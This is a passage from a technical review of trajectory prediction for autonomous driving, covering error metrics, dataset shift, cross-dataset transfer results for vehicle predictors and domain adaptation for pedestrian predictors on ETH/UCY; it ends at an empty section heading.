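# Trajectory prediction for autonomous driving across datasets: why accuracy drops, and how adaptive and meta-learned models respond

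## What a trajectory predictor does and how its errors are measured

Trajectory prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory predictor is a model that takes in the recent motion of these road users, and usually a map, and outputs their possible future paths. Nearly all current predictors learn from recorded traffic. Each recording comes from particular streets, one set of sensors and one way of turning sensor data into labelled positions, and a predictor tends to lose accuracy when it is moved from the data it learned from (the source) to data from somewhere else (the target). *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that puts several driving datasets into one format, and reports large drops of this sort. It also notes that many studies still train and test on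 a single dataset.

### From recent motion to possible futures

*One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which released the Lyft Level 5 dataset, describes the stages of a conventional self-driving system: perception software turns lidar and camera data into positions of nearby objects, the predictor estimates where those objects will go, and a planner then chooses the vehicle's path. The planner uses the forecasts to discard paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). A bad forecast therefore matters to the extent that it changes what the planner does, and none of the standard error scores measures that effect directly.

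*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) represents a predictor as a function f, where p(future states) = f(past observations). The predictor maps a few seconds of history to a probability distribution over the next few seconds. The durations vary by benchmark. Waymo provides 1 s of history and requires predictions for the next 8 s, nuScenes provides 2 s and requires 6 s, and Argoverse 2 provides 5 s and requires 6 s. Some older benchmarks require only 3 s of prediction.

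The output has to be a distribution because the same past motion can lead to several futures. A car in a lane marked for both straight travel and left turns may do either, and a model limited to a single path might average the two and forecast a path no driver would take. Predictors therefore output a few paths, each with a probability. According to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on a predictor built like a language model, entrants to the Waymo challenge must supply six paths per road user along with their likelihoods.

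Most predictors have an encoder, which compresses the scene into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into paths. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple one, built as a baseline for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, encodes one second of a road user's positions, velocities and bounding box. Separate encoders handle the map lines, the traffic-light states and the interactions between road users. The model combines these encodings into one description, in coordinates centred on the road user being predicted, and a small network decodes it into six paths. During training, the loss counts only the path closest to what happened, so the other five can cover other possibilities.

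Ettinger and colleagues also tested their model with some of its encoders switched off. With motion history alone, the best of the six paths for a vehicle was on average 2.63 m from the truth over 8 s. Adding the map reduced this to 1.54 m, and adding everything else reduced it to 1.34 m. Extrapolating at constant velocity, which yields one path rather than six, gave 11.0 m. Most of the improvement over motion history alone came from the map, which matters because maps differ a lot between datasets. Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, who built *trajdata*, another tool for reading many datasets through one interface, note that nuScenes gives only lane centrelines through junctions, while Lyft Level 5 and nuPlan include the lane edges as well.

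### Error measures

All the common scores compare predicted positions with the true positions later in the recording. Here, y(t) is the true position at time step t, ŷ(t) is the predicted one, and T is the last step.

- ADE, average displacement error, is the mean distance over the whole path: (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖.
- FDE, final displacement error, is the distance at the end: ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖.
- minADE and minFDE are the same errors for the best of K predicted paths. K is usually 6.
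- Miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends more than 2 m from the truth.
- Brier-minFDE is minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the best path.
- Negative log-likelihood is −log q, where q is the probability density that the model placed on what actually happened.

Suppose a predictor offers two paths for a car. One ends 1.0 m from the car's true endpoint and has probability 0.3, and the other ends 4.0 m away and has probability 0.7. The minFDE is 1.0 m, and the case does not count as a miss, but a planner that acted on the most probable path would use one with a 4.0 m endpoint error. Brier-minFDE partly accounts for this by adding a penalty based on the probability of the closest path, which gives 1.0 + (1 − 0.3)² = 1.49. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be 1.09. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a 1 m reduction in endpoint error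 can offset it even when the closest path has zero probability.

Negative log-likelihood is stricter, but it requires the model to output a spread around each path. With a round Gaussian of standard deviation 1 m on each of the two endpoints, the score (lower is better) is 3.54, or 2.69 with the probabilities swapped. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 m and the original probabilities are kept, the score rises to 6.19 because the model is now overconfident. The paths and the minFDE are unchanged, and only the negative log-likelihood reflects the overconfidence.

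The gap between best-of-six and single-path accuracy is also large in practice. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) includes a snapshot of its public leaderboard from December 2022. The leading entry, BANet, had a minFDE of 1.36 m with six paths and 4.61 m when only one path counted. Another entry had a slightly better six-path minFDE of 1.34 m, but it assigned probabilities to its paths less accurately, so its brier-minFDE was worse, at 1.96 against BANet's 1.92.

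A predictor can also improve its minADE just by outputting more paths. When Ettinger and colleagues let their baseline output more and more paths, minADE kept falling. They proposed mean average precision, a score borrowed from object detection that penalises wrong paths predicted with high confidence. This score peaked at three paths for forecasts 3 s and 5 s ahead, and at six paths for 8 s.

Scores need care when compared across datasets because metric definitions and task difficulty vary. Waymo's miss rate, for example, uses separate thresholds for sideways and lengthwise error that scale with speed and forecast horizon, so it is not equivalent to the 2 m rule. An 8 s forecast will also normally have a larger error than a 3 s one. If a predictor's error is 1.0 m on the dataset it was trained on and 2.0 m on another, some of the difference may only mean that the second test is harder. A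 cleaner comparison uses a single target test set to evaluate both a model trained on another dataset and the same model trained on the target dataset.

Average errors also reveal little about the few hard cases, because most driving is straight and easy to forecast. Feng and colleagues therefore sort cases by "Kalman difficulty", the FDE of a simple filter that extrapolates past motion.

### How a target can differ from a source

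Machine learning normally assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) observe that this seldom holds outside the laboratory. They call the mismatch distributional shift and built a dataset around it. For trajectory prediction, it helps to divide this shift into two kinds.

Sometimes the target scenes have road layouts, weather or mixes of traffic that were rare or absent in the source. Wilson and colleagues counted 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of a planning dataset from four cities, mentions busy Las Vegas junctions with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction. In the formula, this is a change in the distribution of past observations.

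In other cases the scene looks the same but people behave differently in it, so the distribution of futures given the past changes. For example, *NuPlan* describes a local custom among Pittsburgh drivers about who goes first when someone turns left at a junction. The same cars in the same positions at the same kind of junction can therefore have a different likely future in Pittsburgh than in Boston. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of how to detect shift, tests the two kinds of shift separately, using one dataset for changes of weather, city and time of day and another for changes in motion behaviour.

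The remedy depends on whether the scenes or the behaviour is new. If the scenes are new, a larger and more varied training set may include them. If the behaviour is new, more data from the source will not help, and may make the model more confident in wrong predictions, unless the input identifies the city. The model needs data on how people drive in the target city. In practice, moving a model from one city to another changes both the scenes and the behaviour, and usually the sensors and labelling software too, so a single cross-dataset score cannot show which change reduced accuracy.

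A model applied to a shifted dataset would do less harm if it indicated when its predictions were unreliable. The literature distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more data. For example, a driver approaching a junction may know which way she will turn before her motion shows it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data, and more data could reduce it. Malinin and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Calibration is a separate property. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that road users follow about 70% of the paths to which it assigns a probability of 0.7. A predictor that is well calibrated on the source dataset may be poorly calibrated on the target dataset.

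The other response is to change the model. Offline adaptation adjusts a trained predictor with a small set of target data before deployment. Online adaptation adjusts it during use, based on the motion it has just observed. Some online methods update only the last layer of the network.

### The datasets, and what their test sets can show

The table lists the datasets that most of the evidence comes from. Most of the hours and sampling rates for the vehicle datasets are taken from Wilson and colleagues' comparison. The nuPlan figure comes from *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). They released 1,282 hours rather than the 1,500 planned in 2021.

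| Dataset | Place | Size | Sampling rate | What the labels cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 h in 1,000 scenes | 2 Hz | 3D boxes for 23 object classes, drawn by human annotators |
| Argoverse 2 (motion forecasting) | Six US cities | 763 h | 10 Hz | Automatic tracks; five kinds of moving road user count for scoring |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 574 h | 10 Hz | Offline automatic tracks of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists; traffic lights |
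| Lyft Level 5 | One 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto | 1,118 h | 10 Hz | Tracks from the cars' own perception system; traffic lights |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | 1,282 h | 20 Hz | Offline automatic tracks; traffic lights |
| INTERACTION | Six cities in four countries | 16.5 h | 10 Hz | Tracks from drone video of selected sites, such as roundabouts |
| Shifts (vehicle part) | Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Ann Arbor, Modiin, Tel Aviv | 1,667 h | 5 Hz | Automatic tracks of vehicles and pedestrians, with place, season and weather |
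| ETH/UCY | Zurich, Cyprus | 0.7 h, 1,536 pedestrians | 2.5 Hz | Pedestrian positions from fixed cameras |
| JAAD | North America, Europe | 346 short clips | 30 Hz | Pedestrian boxes in dashboard video; crossing behaviour |
| PIE | Toronto | About 6 h | 30 Hz | Pedestrian boxes in dashboard video; crossing intention |

Errors on JAAD and PIE are measured in pixels, rather than in metres as on the other datasets, because their labels mark boxes in a camera image.

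More hours of driving don't necessarily make a dataset more varied. Lyft Level 5 has about 200 times as much driving as nuScenes, but all of it is on one suburban route, whereas Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, picked their 1,000 scenes by hand from two cities that drive on opposite sides of the road. The last column also matters, because a predictor learns the quirks of its data along with the traffic. Software that labels a recording offline can use what happened later, which isn't available to a perception system running live in the car. Ivanovic and colleagues suspect that this is why Lyft's tracks are so much shorter than those of other datasets. They also found vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles apparently moving at more than 60 m/s in both the Lyft and Waymo data, and far fewer overlapping vehicles in INTERACTION, where a drone films from above.

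Many benchmarks keep the true futures of their test set secret, and a server scores the forecasts that entrants upload. This stops people from tuning a model to the answers, but it does not test transfer, because the hidden cases come from the same source as the training cases. Wilson and colleagues randomly divided the 250,000 scenarios of Argoverse 2 into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and test. All three parts share the same six cities, fleet and rules for selecting interesting scenes, and many scenarios may take place at the same junction. Houston and colleagues used a stricter split in one respect, with no Lyft car contributing to more than one part. But all 20 cars drove the same route, so a model that had learned how traffic moves in those particular lanes would still do well.

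In Shifts, Malinin and colleagues deliberately set aside evaluation data that differ from the training data, by location and precipitation in the vehicle part. They assess models' accuracy and uncertainty estimates on both matched and shifted data. For most of the other datasets, the only way to test transfer is to train on one and test on another. Wilson and colleagues did this with two generations of their own data, Argoverse 1.1 and Argoverse 2. When tested on Argoverse 2, a model trained on Argoverse 1.1 had more than twice the minFDE of the same model trained on Argoverse 2. Part of that gap arose because the model trained on the older data had learned to forecast only 3 s ahead, while the test required 6 s.

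## Vehicle predictors trained on one dataset and tested on another

A transfer test needs to remove many mismatches between datasets, such as the difference in forecast length between Argoverse 1.1 and Argoverse 2. Gilles and colleagues reported a gap between datasets in 2022, but their code was not public. Feng and colleagues built UniTraj partly so that other researchers could run such tests, and several later papers reuse its metrics or numbers.

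### One format for three datasets

UniTraj cuts every recording to 8 s, which the main experiments split into 2 s of history and 6 s of future to predict. It centres each scene's coordinates on the vehicle whose path the model must forecast. It records every road user's type, 2D position, velocity, acceleration and heading, but drops bounding-box sizes because Waymo supplies them and nuScenes doesn't. It places a point every 0.5 m along the map lines by linear interpolation, and keeps only the map within 100 m.

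Some differences between the datasets remain after this processing. Interpolating a nuScenes lane from 1 m spacing to 0.5 m adds points but no detail. The nuScenes annotators labelled positions only twice a second, while UniTraj uses ten positions a second, so presumably four in five of the nuScenes positions are interpolated too. UniTraj also keeps each dataset's choice of which vehicles to predict, which affects how hard the test is.

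Feng and colleagues ran three predictors through this pipeline: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). All three are transformers, networks that learn which parts of the input to weigh most heavily. Wayformer had no public code, so the team wrote its own version. They trained each model separately on nuScenes (32,000 vehicle trajectories), Argoverse 2 (180,000) and Waymo (1.8 million), then tested every version on all three validation sets. To check their MTR code, they also ran it in Waymo's official format, where its average minFDE was 1.24 m, compared with 1.23 m for the original. Errors in their copy are therefore unlikely to explain MTR's losses elsewhere.

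### Reading the results by column and by row

The scores below are brier-minFDE, so lower is better.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| MTR | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| MTR | Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 3.06 | 4.68 | 7.16 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.69 | 2.38 | 4.80 |
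| Wayformer | Waymo | 3.12 | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 3.36 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| AutoBot | Waymo | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

Each column uses one test set, so reading down it within one model compares training sets. Tested on Argoverse 2, MTR scores 2.08 when trained on Argoverse 2, 3.63 when trained on Waymo and 4.50 when trained on nuScenes. The Waymo-trained version is 75% worse than the one trained on Argoverse 2.

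Each row shows one trained model tested on different datasets. MTR trained on Waymo scores 2.13 on Waymo and 3.10 on nuScenes, a rise of 0.97. MTR trained on nuScenes scores 2.86 on nuScenes, so 0.73 of that rise would remain even with a model trained on the target dataset. The other 0.24 comes from having trained on Waymo instead. The row shows the change an operator would see on taking an existing model somewhere new. The column, which compares models tested on the same dataset, is the better guide to how much target data could help.

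The drop in accuracy is very uneven. MTR's error on nuScenes is 8% higher when it is trained on Waymo instead of nuScenes, but training on nuScenes raises its error on Waymo by 246%. Wayformer does almost as well on nuScenes when trained on Waymo (an error of 3.12) as when trained on nuScenes (3.06). Feng and colleagues write that all the models decline significantly on other datasets, which seems too strong for this Wayformer result.

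One reason for the small gap is that the nuScenes-trained model is a weak reference. It learned from 32,000 trajectories, while the Waymo-trained model learned from about 56 times as many, and a model trained on all three datasets beats both. Comparing the columns therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with the effect of more data. Dataset size isn't the only cause of the gaps, since Feng and colleagues still found them after giving every dataset the same number of samples.

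The worst transfers score badly on every measure. When MTR is trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, its minFDE is 6.72 m, so even its closest path typically ends more than a car's length from the true endpoint. All six of its paths miss by more than 2 m in 71% of cases, compared with 22% for MTR trained on Waymo. The transferred model also assigns probabilities poorly. Its average penalty for giving too little probability to the closest path, calculated as brier-minFDE minus minFDE, is 0.66, compared with 0.35 for the Waymo-trained model. Giving all six paths equal probability would produce a penalty of (1 − 1/6)², or 0.69, so the transferred model is barely better than that at identifying which of its paths is right.

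Synthetic data transferred even worse. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 scenarios that a simulator generated from simple rules, and its brier-minFDE on nuScenes was 14.35, about four times that of a version trained on nuScenes.

A model's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets. On both Argoverse 2 and Waymo, AutoBot has the worst brier-minFDE of the three models when trained on the same dataset, but the best when trained on either of the other two. On nuScenes it has the worst score regardless of the training dataset, so AutoBot, the smallest model, is not consistently the most robust.

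Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because it gives one number per cell and no spread across repeated training runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, the score for AutoBot trained and tested on nuScenes is 3.55 rather than 3.36. The tables are also inconsistent in at least one place. For AutoBot trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, brier-minFDE exceeds minFDE by 1.04, although the penalty that separates the two metrics can't be larger than 1. These problems are too small to explain a gap of 2 or 5, but a difference of 0.06 could be noise.

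### What a dataset swap leaves open

This kind of experiment measures how much accuracy a given model loses between two datasets, but it can't identify the cause. In UniTraj's table, the city, the sensors, the rules for selecting scenes and the amount of training data all change together. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by testing AutoBot across cities within nuPlan, where it also lost accuracy.

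This also doesn't show that a car would drive less safely, because no planner uses the forecasts and every vehicle chosen for prediction counts equally, whether or not it could get in the car's way. An extra 3 m of error on a car pulling away ahead may change nothing, but a much smaller error about whether an oncoming driver will yield could matter a great deal.

### Changing only the road layout or the time of day

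Two other studies made smaller moves between datasets. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces GNeVA, a predictor designed to cope with unfamiliar scenes. GNeVA first forecasts where a vehicle will end up, as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions over the map, and a second network then fills in the path. For each bell, GNeVA outputs a range of plausible centres and spreads, where an ordinary network would output one of each. It does this with variational Bayes, a way of approximating a probability distribution over unknown quantities. Averaging over that range gives a mixture of Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians and so assign more probability to surprising endpoints. The centres depend on the map and the traffic, but the spreads depend only on the traffic, so that the model doesn't learn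 to associate a particular road shape with a particular level of uncertainty.

Lu and colleagues trained GNeVA on either the first Argoverse dataset or INTERACTION, the collection of drone recordings, and tested it on both with forecasts of 3 s. On Argoverse, its minFDE was 1.06 m after training on Argoverse and 1.34 m after training on INTERACTION. On INTERACTION, it was 0.64 m after training on INTERACTION and 0.91 m after training on Argoverse. They conclude that the model loses more accuracy when it is trained on INTERACTION and tested on Argoverse, and they attribute this to Argoverse's greater diversity. But the error grows by almost the same distance in both directions (0.28 m and 0.27 m), and by a smaller percentage in the direction they call worse (26%, against 42%). These increases are much smaller than most of those in UniTraj, but an endpoint 3 s away is easier to predict than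 one 6 s away, and no other model was tested on the same two transfers. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Bayesian design helps.

Their other test stayed inside INTERACTION and changed only the type of junction. These are the minFDE values in metres:

| Trained on | Tested on intersections | Tested on roundabouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Roundabouts | 1.39 | 1.08 |
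| Full dataset | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues compare the results along each row, where the model stays the same and the test roads change. The intersection model gets only about 10% worse on roundabouts, which they take as a sign that it generalises. However, it is 44% worse on roundabouts than a model trained on them. The roundabout model's error rises by 29% on intersections (5% in the paper's text, which doesn't match the table), yet it does as well there as the model trained on intersections. The most likely explanation is that intersections are harder to predict, so comparing along the rows makes a model seem to generalise worse to intersections and better to roundabouts. Training on the full dataset roughly halves the error on intersections and cuts it by about 30% on roundabouts, even compared with a model trained on roundabouts alone.

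Switching junctions still changes the map. In *INT2*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the map fixed by recording 16 intersections in one city with pole-mounted cameras and lidar. They labelled the 40% of segments with the most interactions "rush hour" and the rest "non-rush hour". The labels don't depend on time of day, although most rush-hour segments fall between 7 and 9 am or 5 and 8 pm. The team then trained M2I, a predictor for pairs of interacting road users, on one kind of traffic and tested its 8 s forecasts on the other.

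The switch made little difference for pairs of vehicles. When M2I forecast each vehicle separately, its minFDE on rush-hour traffic was 4.70 m with rush-hour training and 4.84 m without. On quieter traffic, it was 5.38 m with quieter-traffic training and 5.44 m without. These increases in error of 3% and 1% are far smaller than most of the gaps between datasets, so a change in traffic level at a familiar junction seems to be a mild shift for vehicle pairs. This comparison is rough because the metrics and models differ from UniTraj's.

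Vehicle-pedestrian pairs were more sensitive. In quiet traffic, the vehicle error was 10.09 m for the model trained on quiet hours and 12.33 m for the one trained on rush hour. But in rush-hour traffic, the quiet-hours model did slightly better than the rush-hour model, at 9.60 m against 10.12 m. Yan and colleagues suggest that people act more cautiously or more aggressively depending on the hour and on whether they are driving or walking. In the example scenes they plotted, models trained on quiet hours predicted faster and more varied movement. Their explanation is plausible, but rush-hour scenes are also denser, and this split can't separate the effect of density from that of changed behaviour.

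### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

The results so far date from 2023 or 2024. *RetroMotion* (2025) trains a model on Waymo and tests it on Argoverse 2 with UniTraj's metrics, so its results can be compared fairly directly with the earlier ones. The model has 24 million parameters. It forecasts each road user's path separately, then revises the forecasts for pairs that interact. The transfer test scores only the separate forecasts. Each predicted path is a sum of smooth cosine curves, described by 16 numbers per coordinate instead of 80 positions. This prevents sudden jumps, and *RetroMotion* argues that it also makes the model less sensitive to noise specific to one dataset.

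In the table, every model faces Argoverse 2. The first row gives the home-trained MTR from Feng and colleagues as a reference.

| Model | Trained on | brier-minFDE | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | Argoverse 2 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| MTR | Waymo | 3.63 | 3.14 | 0.44 |
| Wayformer | Waymo | 3.60 | 3.14 | 0.45 |
| AutoBot | Waymo | 3.23 | 2.41 | 0.40 |
| RetroMotion | Waymo | 3.51 | 2.84 | 0.31 |

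Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. RetroMotion misses about as rarely as an MTR trained on Argoverse 2, an improvement over the older transferred models. However, its average endpoint error is still more than a metre larger than that MTR's, and AutoBot beats it on both distance-based scores. Because RetroMotion's misses are rare but its average error is high, much of the remaining error probably comes from a minority of cases where all six paths are far off. The comparison is imperfect because *RetroMotion* appears to have kept Waymo's 1 s of history, while UniTraj used 2 s. The paper also gives no score for RetroMotion trained on Argoverse 2, so the model's own drop is unknown. It likewise gives no score for RetroMotion trained on V2X-Seq, the dataset in its second test, which has views from vehicles and from roadside sensors. In that test, RetroMotion scored 2.04 in brier-minFDE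 against 2.36 for Wayformer, with both models trained on Waymo.

*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) also found poor transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2, despite Waymo's larger training set. *STEP* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing predictors, tested models trained on Argoverse 2 on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. They were substantially worse on every metric than models trained on rounD. The ranking of the predictors also changed. FJMP was comparable to Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much worse on rounD, where ADAPT generally did best among the models trained only on Argoverse 2.

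Some of the newer tests use relatively easy pairs of datasets. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) tests transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, the direction with the smallest gap in UniTraj. *MoCAR* (2026) tests transfer from Argoverse 2 to the first Argoverse, an older dataset from the same project with a forecast half as long. Good scores on such pairs would not show that a model can handle harder ones.

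Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, took more care to test their model on unfamiliar streets. NuPlan and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore, so a model trained on one could be tested on streets it had already seen. The team therefore trained only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes before testing on nuScenes. In a second experiment, they trained on a tenth of Waymo and tested on nuPlan. Their model combines equations for how a wheeled vehicle can move with map features designed to be independent of the city. They report that it clearly outperforms other predictors in these zero-shot tests, in which the model sees no target data beforehand. These comparisons with other transferred models don't measure the remaining gap to a model trained on the target dataset.

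*COTTA* (2026) tests a model trained on Argoverse 2 on recordings that two vehicles made on fixed routes in Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea, and compares this zero-shot use with training from scratch on the Korean data. More studies of current models would need to include a comparison with training on the target data before anyone could say that the gap has closed. On the evidence so far, newer models have reduced some errors under transfer, but a substantial gap remains on at least some dataset pairs.

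In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, the broadest recent study, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the size of an accuracy drop can be predicted. They put 24 datasets into a common format and examined all 552 ordered pairs, scoring forecasts 3 s ahead. They first trained one network on all the datasets together. The network compresses each road user's situation into 32 numbers, which it uses to reconstruct past motion and predict future motion. Each dataset is then represented by a set of points, which they summarise by its mean and covariance, as if it were Gaussian.

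Westny and colleagues compare two clouds using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = ∫ P log(P/Q). It is large when P has substantial probability where Q has almost none, and swapping P and Q changes the result. This asymmetry suits the problem because, if P is the target and Q the source, a narrow target inside a broad source gives a small divergence, while a broad target with a narrow source gives a large one. Transfer between nuScenes and Waymo shows a similar asymmetry in UniTraj. Westny and colleagues report that the divergences correlate strongly with how well models transfer, both zero-shot and after further training on the target. This could help a developer choose which existing dataset to start from. The measure needs recordings from the target, so developers can't use it for a city where nobody has collected any.

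## Pedestrian predictors tested in unfamiliar scenes

ETH/UCY, the standard pedestrian benchmark, contains five recorded scenes: ETH and Hotel in Zurich, and Univ, Zara1 and Zara2 in Cyprus. Moving a predictor between these scenes changes less than moving it between vehicle datasets. Many predictors built for ETH/UCY use only pedestrians' positions, without a map, so the main differences between scenes are how many people there are and how they walk.

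Studies usually train on four of the five scenes and test on the fifth. In *Adaptive Trajectory Prediction via Transferable GNN*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the test harder by training on one scene and testing on each of the other four, which gives 20 training-test pairs. The predictor receives 8 frames of each person's motion (3.2 s) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 s). It generates 20 sample paths, and only the one closest to the true path is scored, so the paper's ADE and FDE are minADE and minFDE with K = 20.

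### One training scene, four test scenes

*Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) reports these scores for five predictors that have no mechanism for adapting. The predictors' average ADE ranges from 1.22 m to 1.38 m. The table shows the scores in metres for SGCN, one of the two best, which models pedestrians as a graph whose links represent how they influence one another.

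| Trained on | ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara1 | Zara2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETH | – | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Hotel | 3.22 | – | 1.38 | 2.62 | 1.58 |
| Univ | 1.14 | 0.70 | – | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Zara1 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 | – | 0.48 |
| Zara2 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.51 | – |

The worst transfer is from Hotel to ETH, where the closest of 20 predicted paths ends 5.18 m from the true endpoint on average. Training on one Zara scene and testing on the other gives an ADE of about 0.5 m.

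These scores understate how much accuracy drops in a new scene, because Xu and colleagues trained SGCN and the other baselines on the target's validation set as well as on the source. Without that extra data, SGCN's average error rises from 1.07 m to 1.80 m across the five pairs for which they report the comparison. Between Zara1 and Zara2 it rises from 0.48 m to 1.12 m, so the low errors between the Zara scenes depend partly on training on the target scene.

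### Why the direction matters

Walking speed explains part of the pattern. In Xu and colleagues' statistics, pedestrians move fastest in ETH (0.437) and slowest in Hotel (0.178), with Zara1 at 0.369 and Zara2 and Univ at about 0.205. The paper labels these speeds as metres per second, but they are so low that they may be metres per 0.4 s frame. The ratios are the same either way. When SGCN trains on Hotel, its errors on the other four scenes rank in the same order as their speeds, from 3.22 m on ETH down to 1.38 m on Univ. When it trains on ETH, the order reverses and the slowest scene has the largest error. A model would produce both patterns if it learned a typical pace in training and applied it to people who walk at a different one.

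But a mismatch in pace should add about the same error in either direction, and the error from Hotel to ETH is almost twice as large as from ETH to Hotel. ETH also seems to be a harder scene to predict. In *TRAJEVO*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a constant-velocity model, which extends a person's current motion in a straight line and needs no training. Its ADE was 1.01 m on ETH and 0.32 m on Hotel. Pedestrians in ETH also have about twice the average acceleration of those in Hotel. The greater difficulty of ETH accounts for some, but probably not all, of the 1.54 m difference between the two directions.

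Speed can't be the only factor, because pedestrians in Zara1 walk almost twice as fast as those in Zara2, yet models transfer best between these two scenes. Both were recorded at the same place, and Xu and colleagues suggest that similar surroundings lead people to move in similar ways.

Which direction of transfer gives lower error can depend on the model, so an asymmetry found with one predictor is weak evidence about the scenes themselves. Ivanovic and colleagues observe much lower errors from ETH to either Zara scene than in the reverse direction, and they link this to differences in region and layout. Their own adaptive model, which averages 0.59 m over the 20 scene pairs, shows this pattern. SGCN shows the opposite for ETH and Zara1, with an error of 1.26 m from ETH to Zara1 and 1.05 m from Zara1 to ETH.

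### Making the source and target look alike

Xu and colleagues designed the 20-pair test for T-GNN, a transferable graph neural network meant to reduce the gap by learning features that are similar in both scenes. A graph network with shared weights processes the source and target scenes and produces a list of numbers for each pedestrian. The two sets of lists can't be compared directly because the scenes can contain very different numbers of people, with an average of 2.6 per sequence in ETH and 25.7 in Univ. T-GNN therefore takes a weighted sum of the lists in each scene, using a learned weight for each pedestrian, and the weights in a scene add up to 1. This gives one vector for the source, c_s, and one for the target, c_t, both of the same length.

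Training then minimises two terms together:

L = L_pred + λ · ‖c_s − c_t‖² / D

L_pred is the negative log-likelihood of the true future paths in the source scene. The second term penalises the distance between the two vectors, D is the number of features per pedestrian per frame, and λ weights the alignment. The average ADE was lowest, at 0.96 m, with λ = 1. It rose to 1.19 m with λ = 0.01. With λ = 10 it rose to 1.31 m, presumably because aligning the scenes that strongly removed useful information.

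That average of 0.96 m is 21% below SGCN's, and T-GNN has a lower ADE on all 20 pairs. The gain comes from the alignment with target data, not from a better underlying network. On the five pairs mentioned above, T-GNN averages 0.80 m with the alignment and 1.81 m without it or any target data, which is almost the same as SGCN. The hardest transfer, from Hotel to ETH, still has an error of 2.54 m. This may be a limit of the approach, since T-GNN learns to turn features into future paths only from the source. If people in the target scene respond differently to the same situation, matching the features will not correct the prediction.

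Ivanovic and colleagues object to the protocol because T-GNN trains on data from the target's validation set. The test environment is therefore not new to the model, which makes it hard to say how well it adapts to one that is. T-GNN does, however, use only the 8 observed frames from that set, whereas the baselines it beats also used the futures. This restriction is rather artificial, since anyone who can track a pedestrian for 3.2 s can usually obtain the true future simply by tracking the same person for another 4.8 s. T-GNN also does better with half of the target data than a version of itself trained directly on all of it (1.13 m on the five pairs), a surprising result that other teams would need to reproduce before anyone relied on it.

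T-GNN's result is best understood as offline adaptation. Ivanovic and colleagues use a stricter protocol, training only on the source scene's training data and testing on the whole target scene, so their scores and T-GNN's are not fully comparable.

*Cross-domain Trajectory Prediction with CTP-Net* (2021) adapted a pedestrian predictor from a labelled source to an unlabelled target before Xu and colleagues, who describe their work as the first on this problem. Most pedestrian predictors are still non-adaptive, according to *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN with Hierarchical Envelope Adversarial Domain* (2026), which proposes another alignment method. TrajICL, the model in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (NeurIPS 2025), instead receives example trajectories along with the case to be predicted and adapts to them without changing its weights.

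### Simple rules on an unseen dataset

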